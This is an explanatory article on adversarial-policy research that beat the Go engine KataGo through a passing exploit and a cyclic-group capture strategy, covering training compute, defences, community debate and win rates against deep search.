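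Later training steps took much more compute than earlier ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the first version of the cyclic-adversary that beat Latest without search at 164 GPU-days, about 1% of the compute used to train Latest. By then the adversary had completed 227 million of its 545 million training steps, so the first 42% of the steps took only 7% of its total compute.

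Later versions of the adversary reached high win rates well before training ended. With 4.7% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against defended Latest with 4,096 visits, and with 7.6% it won 94%. The last 1,017 GPU-days raised that win rate only to 95.7%, although by then the adversary was training against deeper searches.

### Is 14% a small share?

Whether the Go attack needed more training than earlier attacks, relative to its victim, depends on the measure used. Gleave and colleagues trained their robot adversaries for 20 million time steps, under 3% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion their victims had trained for. That figure measures experience, and by the equivalent measure the cyclic-adversary trained on 1.8% as many games as KataGo, so the Go attack looks about as efficient as the earlier ones. The robot victims also did no search, so training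 against them didn't require the compute that search takes.

Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100. That is more than four times what Wu needed in 2019 to train a superhuman KataGo from scratch, so anyone with enough compute to train the adversary could train a very strong Go program instead.

That program would still be a poor way to beat Latest. KataGo's documented run had used 2,223 GPU-days by about day 59, when its best networks were rated roughly 1,500. The run finished at 1,919, but about 230 points of that gain came from reducing the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) near the end. If a shorter run had gained as much from the same step, its final network would have been nearly 200 points behind the 2020 network and should have won about a quarter of its games against it. It would have done worse against Latest, which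 is stronger still. The cyclic-adversary, trained with the same amount of compute, wins nearly all of its games.

The computation needed to train an adversary can also be used as a measure of how hard a weakness is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* illustrates this with two chess players, one who resigns every game and one who is excellent but loses to a single clever line. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both have the worst possible exploitability score, but learning to beat the second takes much more training. By this measure, the weakness to cycles was far harder to find than the weakness in passing, since the finished cyclic-adversary took 109 times as much computation to train as the adversary that exploited passing.

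These figures measure the compute one method used, and a better method might find the same flaw with less. The GPU-days for the two adversaries also leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas. However, an attacker needs to train an adversary only once, and people who have seen the cyclic attack can use it without training anything. Tseng and colleagues report that later adversaries against better-defended networks used from under 5% to 26% as much compute as training their victims did, so 14% was not unusually high or low.

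### Why the adversaries do not count as better players

Low training compute alone does not show that a program is an attack. A more efficient training method might one day produce a program stronger than KataGo with a fraction of the compute, and Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call that an attack. Their main evidence that the adversaries are attacks is therefore that weak human players beat them.

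One of the paper's authors, a Go novice, played both adversaries by hand and beat the pass-adversary overwhelmingly with either colour. The games against the cyclic-adversary were closer, but the novice still won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White.

The team also ran the cyclic-adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, because a few games played by an interested party would be weak evidence of its strength. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a player who knows the basics but is still many ranks below a strong amateur.

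These games were arguably unfair to the adversary, because its search still predicted replies with KataGo's network even though a human was choosing them. The team concedes this, but doubts that a better model of the human would have changed much, because the adversaries have trouble even with other versions of KataGo. As the pass-adversary trained, it kept beating Latest nearly every time, but its win rate against the older checkpoint 127 fell to around 22%. The cyclic-adversary won all 1,048 of its test games against defended Latest without search, but does badly against checkpoint 39, the first opponent in its curriculum. Both adversaries had access to a network closely related to their opponent's, yet did worse against the weaker player.

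Victim-play encourages this kind of specialisation because training doesn't discourage bad moves that the victim never punishes. An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noticed that even after the adversary reaches a winning position, it often blunders the win away several times before it finally captures the group. It can still win because its victim is unlikely to find the refutation. According to this player, people who use the same trick almost always close off every way for the engine to come back once they have a won position.

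## The passing attack

The pass-adversary beats KataGo by getting it to pass and end the game while KataGo is behind on the official count. To a human player, the same board usually looks like an easy win for KataGo. Both judgments can be correct because the computer rules for dead stones differ from human practice.

### Tromp-Taylor scoring

Human players agree on which stones are dead, but programs that play thousands of games without a referee need a rule a computer can apply. Researchers often use the Tromp-Taylor rules. After two passes, each player gets one point for every stone they have on the board, plus one for every empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player. Nobody removes dead stones, so players have to capture any enemy stones they want removed before the game ends. A poster in *Bug in KataGo 9x9*,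 a thread on the forum of the Online Go Server (OGS), compares passing too early under these rules to passing with an unfinished border under human ones.

This example uses a 7-by-7 board and ignores komi. Black (B) has a wall on column 2, with column 1 empty behind it. White (W) has a wall on column 3, and columns 4 to 7 are empty except for one black stone.

```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7
. B W . . . .
. B W . . . .
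. B W . . . .
. B W . . B .
. B W . . . .
. B W . . . .
. B W . . . .
```

If both players consider the lone stone dead, they remove it under human rules. White then gets 7 points for its wall and 28 for the empty columns, and Black gets 7 for its wall and 7 for column 1, so White wins 35 to 14.

Under Tromp-Taylor rules the stone stays on the board. The 27 empty points around it touch both a black stone and White's wall, so they count for neither player. White scores only the 7 points of its wall, and Black wins with 15, including one for the lone stone.

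White loses this game only by passing too soon. Under area scoring, White can play inside its own area without losing points, because each stone covers a point that White would have counted anyway. If Black keeps passing, White can capture the lone stone in four moves. White could also place a single stone in Black's territory in column 1, which would make the rest of that column neutral and leave the score at 8 to 8. In a real game, White would then win on komi.

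KataGo uses a modified version of these rules. Before counting, it removes any stones that lie inside the opponent's pass-alive territory. To qualify, a region must meet two conditions:

1. Every group around it is pass-alive, so it is safe even if its owner keeps passing.
2. At most one point in the region is not directly next to those groups, which leaves the enemy no room to build a living group inside.

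A program can check both conditions exactly, without judging how well anyone would play. White's area in the example fails both. If White kept passing, Black could fill columns 4 to 7 and capture the whole wall with the last stone, and 21 of the region's 28 points do not touch the wall. Black therefore still wins 15 to 7 under the modification.

### How the pass-adversary wins

Wang and colleagues show a game in which the adversary, playing Black, beats Latest without search. Black holds the bottom-right corner, where White has no stones. White dominates the rest of the board, but black stones are scattered through its large area in the top left. White passes, Black passes, and the game ends. Black scores the corner, while the empty points in the top left count for neither player because black stones touch them.

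This game is the 7-by-7 example on a larger scale, and the other games are similar. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes a smaller territory in a corner, leaves the rest to KataGo, and places weak stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win by a wide margin. For the attack to work, the adversary must be ahead on the raw count before KataGo captures them, and KataGo must pass at that moment.

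The best version of the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. It wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points. It also wins on every board size from 7-by-7 upwards, although on the smaller boards it sometimes plays around the edge instead of mainly in one corner.

The team then looked at how Latest evaluated its position in a sample of 250 games. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three (1.2%), in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, or roughly 248 points to 113 on a 361-point board, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.3 points.

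The adversary's much smaller network forecast the scores with a typical error of less than two points. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and result, was 3.18. Latest's was 49,742, equivalent to an error of about 223 points. Latest's average forecast differed from the average result by 134.5 + 86.3, or about 221 points, so nearly all of its error comes from making the same mistake in game after game. The adversary had the advantage of training on such games, but its accuracy shows that a neural network can learn to score these boards. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Latest fails because the games look very different from those it played against itself.

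### A little search stops it

The pass-adversary's win rate falls sharply as the victim searches more. When Latest used 8 visits, the adversary won 15.3% of its games with the sample version of A-MCTS and 87.8% with the recursive version. At 16 visits the recursive version won 8%, and from 32 visits the adversary could not exploit Latest. Giving the adversary more visits did not help.

Search prevents this mistake so well because the mistake is only two moves deep. If KataGo's search reaches its own pass followed by the opponent's pass, the game is over, so the search uses the actual score instead of the value head's estimate and finds that passing loses. With very few visits, the search may never explore the opponent's pass, because the policy head gives it too little probability. When Latest plays on to the end, it fills the board and the adversary loses.

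### Cruder versions of the attack

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the adversary's strategy was more sophisticated than scattering stones. They wrote four simple programs that pass whenever the victim has passed and a second pass would win. The first plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room. The second fills that ring in order, forming a spiral. The third plays random legal moves anywhere, and the fourth is the Mirror Go program.

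Playing along the edge worked best, winning 45% of games when Latest played Black without search. The simple programs mostly won through komi, so they almost never won as Black. Komi presumably decided these games because both sides had spoiled most of each other's territory, so each player's score was little more than the number of stones they had on the board, which was similar for both. None of the programs did well once Latest had four visits.

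The older checkpoint 127 did far worse. Without search, it lost every game to both the edge program and the program that played random moves, although it had faced much stronger opponents in self-play. An attacker would therefore not need to train anything to exploit checkpoint 127's weakness in passing. Latest was more resistant to random stones, but the trained adversary still beat it nearly every time.

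One of the paper's authors, a player weaker than 20 kyu, tried to copy the adversary by hand after watching some of its games. This failed against KataGo with the settings used in the experiments, which suggests that the adversary's exact moves matter. The author did beat NeuralZ06, an 8-dan bot on the Go server KGS that ran a KataGo network without search, by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules. But NeuralZ06 had the friendlyPassOk option switched on, which makes KataGo pass more readily when the game seems to be over. That option exists to please human opponents, who would have removed the dead stones, so this win is much weaker evidence of a flaw than the adversary's wins.

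### Did KataGo really lose?

The first version of the paper, in November 2022, described only the passing attack, and many Go players were unimpressed. In a Reddit thread started by the user xutw21, a 6-dan player called the research worthless and an insult to the Go community. Others objected that KataGo had correctly treated the scattered stones as dead. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the OGS forum, one poster wrote that the adversary had beaten the rule set, not KataGo.

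These critics were right that KataGo would have won under human rules. OGS does not offer Tromp-Taylor rules, and one forum poster found that its automatic scoring handled an example game correctly under Chinese rules. The idea of exploiting a bot's passing was also not new in 2022. A former moderator recalled that a cheat had once found a way to make a bot pass too early and used it from several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected bots, which returned within days after a fairly easy fix.

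A more serious objection was that KataGo had learned to pass as people do, and that the researchers had then scored its games under rules it had not prepared for. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, replied in xutw21's thread that KataGo receives the rules as part of its input, that it had trained on Tromp-Taylor-like rules, and that the team had scored the games with KataGo's own code. The team also switched off the features that make KataGo pass in a friendlier way during the experiments.

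Gleave overstated KataGo's use of Tromp-Taylor scoring by writing that KataGo had trained primarily with it. KataGo's training varies the rules from game to game. Wu later estimated for Wang and colleagues that the modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% ignoring details such as the ko rule. That still made them at least as common as any other combination of rules. The exact percentage matters less than it seems, because every area-scoring rule set KataGo has ever supported would count the example games as losses for KataGo, as a member of the team pointed out in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

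Much of the argument was about the modification for pass-alive territory. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, argued on Reddit that it accounted for the whole exploit, because KataGo had no reason to learn to capture dead stones in such territory if its training games did not require it. Gleave answered that the modification did not apply because the territory in the example games was not pass-alive. If KataGo kept passing, the adversary could eventually capture the stones around that territory. Pelrine then agreed that there seemed to be more to the result than a trick with the rules, and later joined the team as its Go expert. A LessWrong commenter who had made the same objection withdrew it after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

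Gleave also used one of these games to show how narrow the adversary's advantage can be. The adversary's own corner was not pass-alive either, and counted as its territory only because it contained no white stones. White would have won on komi if it had even one dead stone there.

Two further pieces of evidence count against the idea that KataGo was simply playing by human rules. First, KataGo stops passing when it searches with more visits, although the rules stay the same. If passing won under the rules it was using, more search would give it no reason to stop. Second, the value head receives the scoring rule as input and still predicts a win by well over 100 points on boards where that rule makes KataGo lose. The network without search is therefore making a mistake under the rules it was given, even if that mistake would rarely matter against people.

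It is less clear why training had not corrected the mistake. Wang, the paper's other lead author, wrote on LessWrong that KataGo "was trained to be aware of" this technicality. A commenter objected that although KataGo's code applies the rule correctly, its network may have seen too few positions where the rule mattered. The team replied that the network learns to imitate its own search, so it should learn to avoid whatever the search avoids.

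That reply holds only for positions that come up in training. One Reddit user suggested that KataGo rarely learns to punish hopeless stones placed in enemy territory, because its search finds that such moves fail and so it does not play them in self-play. Another noted that a losing player in self-play usually keeps playing, so most dead stones are gone by the time the game ends. Both accounts fit the team's conjecture that the games were too unfamiliar, but nobody in these discussions counted how often such positions appear in KataGo's training data.

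### How much search should count as a fair test

Wu took part in the Reddit thread as icosaplex and called the research good and interesting overall. He mainly objected to the team describing KataGo with 64 visits as nearly superhuman. He argued that this estimate came from ordinary games, and that there was no reason to expect the same strength in positions so unlike the ones KataGo had trained on. KataGo used far more than 64 visits in self-play, and serious matches used millions of visits a move. Another user calculated that an inexpensive graphics card could run 100 visits in half a second.

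The early claims about search also proved too strong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a workshop version by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, gives a win rate above 80% against KataGo with near-superhuman search in its abstract. The abstract in xutw21's post gives only "over 50%". A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* quotes Wu, from a chat server, on his attempt to reproduce the losing passes from the published games. Wu found that the network tended to pass without search, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. According to the commenter, he thought a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches against itself was quite plausible. The final paper's results are much closer to Wu's observation than to the early abstracts, although the recursive version of the attack still wins most of its games at 8 visits.

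The passing attack was therefore harmless to anyone using KataGo normally. Gleave accepted on Reddit that search looked promising as a defence, but did not know whether it removed the weakness or only made it harder to exploit. He also thought the attack "a little contrived", but was interested in why self-play had not exposed and corrected such a simple mistake, and whether subtler ones might remain. Wu wondered whether further training on these positions would protect KataGo broadly or only until someone made a slightly different adversary.

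Some researchers questioned the result's novelty instead. A critic on Twitter, quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, pointed out that textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The team answered that most machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail. An experiment was still needed to find such a weakness in a Go network this strong.

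### The pass-alive defence

To find out whether passing was the only reason KataGo lost, Wang and colleagues added a rule to its code. After the search finishes, the code sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. Passing in these cases cannot lose a won game, because KataGo has nothing to gain by playing on.

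The code also stops KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory. Without this restriction, blocking a confident pass would force KataGo to play a move it rated poorly. It could fill in its own liberties and eventually lose territory that had been safe.

Defended Latest beat the pass-adversary in all 1,000 games of one test and all 1,600 of another. Since the defence changes almost nothing except when KataGo may pass, this is good evidence that the adversary had no other way to win, such as capturing KataGo's large groups or outplaying it on the board.

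The defence seems to make KataGo slightly weaker, though the team describes the defended and undefended networks as roughly equal in strength. In direct matches, defended Latest won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The combined 917 wins in 2,000 games are too far below half to be plausibly due to chance.

One likely reason is seki, a standoff in which neither side should move first, so the right choice at the end of a game is often to pass. In the team's example, a seki in the bottom-left corner, neither player should play at either of two marked points. Without the defence, Latest with 128 visits correctly passes. With the defence, it isn't allowed to pass, because those points are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It has to play one of them and lose its own stones.

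Flaws in the defence give attackers a new target, as the adversary that started from checkpoint 63 showed. Anyone who tests a new attack against defended Latest therefore also needs to test it against Latest without the defence, to rule out wins caused by the defence.

The defence also has practical drawbacks. It makes KataGo keep playing long after the result is clear, which is tiresome for human opponents, and it requires programmers who know enough about Go to write an exact test for safe territory. Wu's project made a milder change in KataGo version 1.12.4, improving how the search distinguishes between rules that require players to capture dead stones and rules that do not. The release notes attribute this change to a recently discovered oddity in the program's behaviour and do not mention the attack.

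The pass-alive defence was useful to the researchers mainly because it blocked the easy way to win. By the end of November 2022 they had released a new version of the paper that added the cyclic-adversary.

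## The cyclic attack, move by move

The pass-alive defence stopped KataGo from losing by an early pass, so an adversary had to win on the board. Wang and colleagues added the defence to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack, according to *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games on their website. They then repeated the training against versions of KataGo that had the defence.

The adversary learned to capture a looped, or cyclic, group. An early version of the cyclic-adversary also won all 500 of its games against undefended Latest without search, so the strategy did not depend on a flaw in the defence.

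### How a looped group dies

A ring of stones needs two eyes or enough liberties to survive, like any other group. It can look very safe because its stones are all connected, so the opponent has to capture all of them or none, and any enemy stones inside are cut off. In this simplified example, Black (B) has built a ring of 16 stones around eight white ones (W), and White has surrounded the ring with stones that we assume are safe.

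```
. W W W W W .
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W x W B y
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
. W W W W W .
```

The ring has one liberty left, the point marked y. The white stones inside also have one, marked x.

- If it is Black's turn, Black plays x and captures the eight white stones. The ring then has nine liberties and enough space for two eyes, so it lives.
- If it is White's turn, White plays y and captures all 16 stones of the ring.

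Earlier in such a fight, when the ring still had many outside liberties, any player would have called the white stones inside it dead, because they had only one eye and no way out. That judgment assumes the ring will survive, but White wins by capturing it.

The outcome of the fight also changes the final margin by 50 points. The ring and everything inside it cover 25 intersections, all of which go to the winner of the fight, and each one counts as a gain for one player and a loss for the other.

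In this example the capture is one move away, and even a small search would normally find it. The adversary's better traps close earlier, when the ring still has several liberties but can no longer gain enough of them. The whole plan, which the team's Go expert Kellin Pelrine later copied by hand, goes roughly like this:

1. Place a small group where the victim can surround it.
2. Let the victim surround it, or lure the victim into doing so, until the surrounding stones form a loop.
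3. Surround the loop from the outside.
4. Close off the loop's escapes before the victim defends. Otherwise the victim could connect the loop to a living group, capture some of the stones around it, or make two eyes.
5. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

The fifth requirement is easy to overlook. Pelrine captured the loop in one of his games against a strong bot but still lost, because the bot had enough points elsewhere (see *Human games*).

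### An annotated game

Pelrine, who is ranked 6 dan, comments on a typical game in the paper and on the website's *Game analysis* page. Defended Latest played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary played White with 600 visits a move, after 498 million training steps. By then it had trained against victims with at most 256 visits.

White played badly from the first moves. By move 9, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%, and Pelrine thinks a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage. KataGo's estimate would therefore have been reasonable against an ordinary opponent.

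At move 20, White began building what Pelrine calls a "square 4" group in one quarter of the board, a tactic that appears in game after game. Players generally use that name for a group whose only eye space is a two-by-two square of empty points. Such a group cannot make two eyes even if its owner moves first. If the owner fills one of the four points, the other three form a bend, and the opponent takes the middle one. Black therefore had good reason to treat the group as dead.

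Elsewhere, White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helps the adversary later. KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer white moves there, and the adversary can use those moves to build its encirclement.

At move 74, White started to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left, which formed a loop unconnected to Black's other groups. The loop was apparently still one stone short of closing at the decisive moment. Wang and colleagues cite that position as an example of a nearly complete loop that KataGo misjudges, and they think its network probably treats such loops as closed.

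Move 189 decided the game. Black could still have saved the loop with a straightforward move, and would then have won by a huge margin, but played elsewhere. After that, no move could save the group. Pelrine considers such saving moves trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one, though this is an expert's estimate and not the result of a test with beginners. The paper's text attributes move 189 to the adversary at one point, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the caption for the position describes it as KataGo's mistake.

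White had been losing for about 180 moves before this one mistake reversed the game. Play continued for another 109 moves because defended Latest cannot pass until it has no worthwhile moves left. White won by 83.5 points. The experiments used a komi of 6.5, so the score on the board was about 219 to 142.

Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, until the program suddenly predicts a loss, often just one move before the capture. In a second game on the *Game analysis* page, undefended Latest played White with 4,096 visits. Its estimate changed direction several times, and the adversary captured its group at move 273.

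| Victim's move | Its estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

Some of these changes may have been correct, because the adversary often plays moves that give up a won position, so the victim's real prospects can change from move to move. Or KataGo's search may have found the capture on one turn and missed it on the next. Wang and colleagues show similar swings in another game during a ko fight, in which each threat and reply can delay a capture by two more moves.

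### How the strategy developed in training

The adversary did not use loops at the start of training. The team's Go expert traced how the attack developed by studying games from roughly every tenth of the training run. The sample had five games against each of four defended victims: checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits. Each of the adversary's wins came from a key capture that the victim had misjudged, never just from the victim playing too cautiously.

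The team measures how well hidden a trap is by its moves-to-capture, the number of moves between the victim's last chance to win and the capture. If the number is very small, the victim only needs to look a move or two ahead to see the trap.

Early in training, the adversary quickly learned to beat checkpoint 39 but improved only gradually against the other victims. Its successful traps usually needed few moves to complete a capture, and the expert could not find a consistent strategy behind them. KataGo's early networks seemed to have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position when they played without search.

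By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, and its games followed a pattern. It got the victim to build a very large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with kos and single stones that the victim could capture at any time. The victim failed to respond as the large group ran out of liberties. Often the victim made the last mistake by filling one of the group's two remaining liberties to keep two of its groups connected, which let the adversary fill the other.

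In one game of this kind, defended Latest played Black and could have secured its main group by giving up some stones at the bottom. It chose another move, which let White capture Black's whole right side on the next turn. White did not do so immediately, and the players exchanged a few moves on the left. This gave Black more chances to escape, but Black took none of them.

The target at this stage was sometimes a loop but more often not. The attack also won almost no games against Latest with 4,096 visits, presumably because a search of that size easily finds a capture one move away.

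The adversary's results against checkpoint 39 got worse, although that network is by far the weakest of the victims. The expert hypothesizes that checkpoint 39 plays more defensive moves when it is far ahead. The attack gives away most of the board and leaves many stones in atari. A victim that plays defensively will often capture some of those stones, which can save its large group even if it never detected the threat. Human beginners do something similar when they cannot tell which defensive moves are necessary. Checkpoint 39 still lost a fair number of games, as expected if its defensive moves saved it only by accident.

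From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used loops. The sampled games came from versions about 54 million steps apart, so the expert could not tell exactly when the change happened. The version at 227 million steps, the first to beat Latest without search, may still have relied mainly on the earlier attack.

Forming a loop was not enough to beat a victim that used search. The adversary struggled against Latest with 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million training steps. The expert noticed that successful attacks on this victim seemed to need at least three moves-to-capture, while many of the adversary's traps had fewer. The adversary also still surrounded its targets with kos and stones in atari, as in the earlier attack, even where this no longer helped.

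Near the end of training, the traps became slower and the adversary began to consistently beat victims with more search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* gives a similar timeline, with about 200 million steps to beat Latest without search and another 300 million to beat it reliably at 4,096 visits. Before the late jump in the win rate, the adversary's average margin of defeat against this victim had been shrinking gradually.

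The curriculum probably encouraged the slower traps, because traps that relied on Latest missing an immediate capture would have stopped working as its visits increased. In 25 wins against victims with 1,600 visits, the adversary trained for 498 million steps averaged 6.4 moves-to-capture. The finished adversary averaged 8.4 in 25 wins against Latest with ten million visits. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). But the adversary and the victim both differed between the two samples, and a victim that searches more may simply escape the faster traps.

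### When the attack fails

In Pelrine's ten analysed losses, all against defended Latest with 1,600 visits, the difficult part of the plan was capturing the loop. KataGo had built a loop, or a loop with one stone missing, in every game.

In four of the games, the adversary missed an easy capture, sometimes because its search predicted the moves the victim would make without search. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary's own network may also misjudge loops to some extent, or that the adversary may be too weak at Go to avoid frequent mistakes.

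In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. KataGo broke through the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the loop to another of its groups. It may have detected the danger, but most of these moves were also routine ways to finish a game with a large lead. The six games are therefore weak evidence that KataGo sometimes detects the threat.

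The adversary still lost some games through its own mistakes when the victim searched more deeply. Against a victim with a million visits per move, it lost 9 of 50 games, five of them from winning positions. Across the two sets of losses, the adversary missed a clear chance in 9 of 19 games, so a better player using the same strategy might have won some of them.

When the attack fails, the adversary tends to lose by a wide margin. The *Cyclic attack* page lists 24 sample games against defended or undefended Latest at three search settings. The adversary won 20 of them by between 47.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other four by between 127.5 and 282.5. Wang and colleagues explain that the adversary either captures a large group or gives up almost everything in the attempt. A loss by 282.5 points counts the same as a loss by half a point, so the adversary has little to lose by risking the whole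 game on one capture.

### Why the attack needs a large board

Wang's team tested the adversary against Latest, which used 8,192 visits, on every board size the adversary had trained on. The adversary won games only on boards of 12-by-12 or larger. It also sets up loops only on those sizes, and Wang and colleagues write that this is no coincidence. The pass-adversary, which doesn't need a loop, is not limited to those sizes.

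The most likely reason is a lack of space. In the example at the start of this section, the ring and the stones around it take up a whole 7-by-7 board. A loop along the edge would need fewer stones, but the adversary also needs points elsewhere, and the victim must have other attractive moves to play while the adversary closes in. On a small board, an ordinary move is also more likely to land near the loop and save it by accident.

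Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 11% of the training games were on boards smaller than 12-by-12, but the 9-by-9 and 12-by-12 boards each accounted for 4%, or about 40,000 games. The adversary had the same amount of practice on both but learned to win only on the 12-by-12 board. The comparison is imperfect because a configuration error gave White three points too much komi on the 9-by-9 board during training.

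KataGo's search may also be more effective on small boards. Small boards have fewer legal moves and shorter games, so 8,192 visits can cover more of the possible continuations. If this partly explains the result, the adversary might win on somewhat smaller boards against a victim that searches less.

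## The cyclic attack against deep search

The cyclic attack wins most of its games even when KataGo uses ten million visits a move, far more than it needs to beat any human in ordinary play. The passing attack stops working once KataGo uses 32 visits a move.

### How strong the victims were

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of Latest in two ways. The simpler one used rankings on the Go server KGS, where three bots were running a slightly older KataGo network without search. The bots ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, close to people who ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe. This puts Latest without search roughly among Europe's top 100 players. Server rankings are only a rough guide, because people concentrate less there than in tournaments and some secretly consult an engine. People can also learn to beat a bot by playing it many times.

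The second estimate places Latest on the rating scale of the website goratings.org, where the top human had 3845 points at the time. The team got there by chaining together results between programs:

1. ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits a move, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The team assumed that it would beat the top human at least 90% of the time and placed it 400 points higher, at 4245.
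2. ELF OpenGo's final network was about 150 points stronger than the one that played those games, which gives 4395.
3. The best network from Wu's 2019 paper was about as strong as that final network when both used 1,600 visits. The team assumed that the same would hold at 80,000 visits, and so rated it 4395 too.
4. Cutting the 2019 network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, which leaves 3561.
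5. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits. That is a gap of about 823 points, so Latest without search comes out at 2738.

Search then raises the rating quickly. Latest gained about 325 points from 8 visits and 1,762 from 512.

| Latest's visits per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent at the time |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2738 | Weak professional |
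| 8 | 3063 | Among the world's top 500 |
| 512 | 4500 | 655 points above the top player |

On this scale, Latest passes the best human at around 128 visits. A lead of 655 points means winning about 98 games in 100.

Some steps in the chain are weaker than others. A record of 20 wins in 20 is compatible with a true win rate of 83%, or a lead of about 280 points instead of 400, and only two of the four professionals were in the world's top ten. The fourth step is an extrapolation that assumes about 148 points for each doubling of the visits, whereas Latest gained about 240 per doubling between 8 and 512 visits. The benefit of search seems to shrink as searches get deeper, and if it shrinks faster than the team assumed, the chain underrates Latest. Errors of this size could move the point at which Latest overtakes the best human, but they are very unlikely to make Latest with 4,096 visits weaker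 than the best human.

A larger problem is that adding up rating gaps assumes transitivity, which the attack breaks. The cyclic-adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against Latest with 4,096 visits. That win rate implies a rating about 620 points above an engine rated at least 4500, which would make the adversary by far the strongest Go player in the world, but it ranked around 17 kyu on KGS. The ratings still help predict games between players who play ordinary Go, as all the programs in the chain do, but not games in which an opponent steers the engine into positions it misjudges.

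Whether such an engine still counts as superhuman depends partly on how the word is defined. The LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* got its title because strong humans could now beat the best programs. Commenters objected that "solved" means something else when applied to games, and that it had taken a large computation to find the winning strategy. The poster replied that a player who wins with prepared knowledge still wins, and renamed the post to say there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet.

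### Win rates from no search to ten million visits

The finished cyclic-adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these games.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended Latest | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Latest | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Defended Latest | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
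| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| Latest | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 68.6–91.4% |
| Latest | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5–83.8% |

The adversary does at least as well against undefended Latest as against defended Latest. The drop between 4,096 visits and a million is too large to be chance, but the drop from 82% to 72% could easily be chance with only 50 games at each setting. (Wang and colleagues also report a 76.7% win rate at ten million visits in an appendix, without giving the number of games.) The lower end of the last interval is above 50%, so the adversary almost certainly wins more often than it loses at that setting.

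Ten million visits per move is an impractical amount of search. It takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. At that rate, KataGo's moves alone would have taken over six days in the shortest sample game from *Adversarial policies in Go* at this setting, which lasted 306 moves. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits against professionals. KataGo did about 16,000 times as much arithmetic per move as the adversary, ignoring any reuse of stored evaluations.

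To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team ran the search in parallel, with 10 threads for a million visits and 1,024 for ten million. This makes each visit somewhat less useful, because each thread selects its path before the other threads' results are available. A single-threaded search of ten million visits would be stronger, so the 72% win rate may slightly overstate the adversary's strength.

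In ordinary games, going from 4,096 visits to ten million would add over 1,600 rating points, at 148 points for each of more than eleven doublings. Against the adversary, the same increase changed the odds from 36 to 1 against KataGo to about 2.6 to 1 against, a gain of only about 460 points. The comparison is crude, since the gain per doubling probably keeps falling and the sample at ten million visits is small, but most of the usual benefit of search still seems to be missing.

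The published win rates rose as the team trained the adversary further. When the attack first appeared, a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* quoted 72.6% against Latest with 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues' January 2023 abstract reported over 77% against superhuman search. The final figure, over 97%, came from an adversary that had trained against much deeper searches. 2,048 visits therefore gives far less protection than the first result suggested.

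### Replaying the decisive positions

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if search does not help KataGo judge loops any better. The adversary usually predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions get worse with more search. KataGo might also build fewer loops when it searches more. Finally, a victim that searches much more than the ones in training is less familiar to the adversary.

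An older adversary, which Wang and colleagues had trained for 498 million steps, won all of its games against defended Latest when it simulated the victim's search in full, and fewer when it did not. At the settings in that test, deeper search protected KataGo mainly by making its moves harder to predict.

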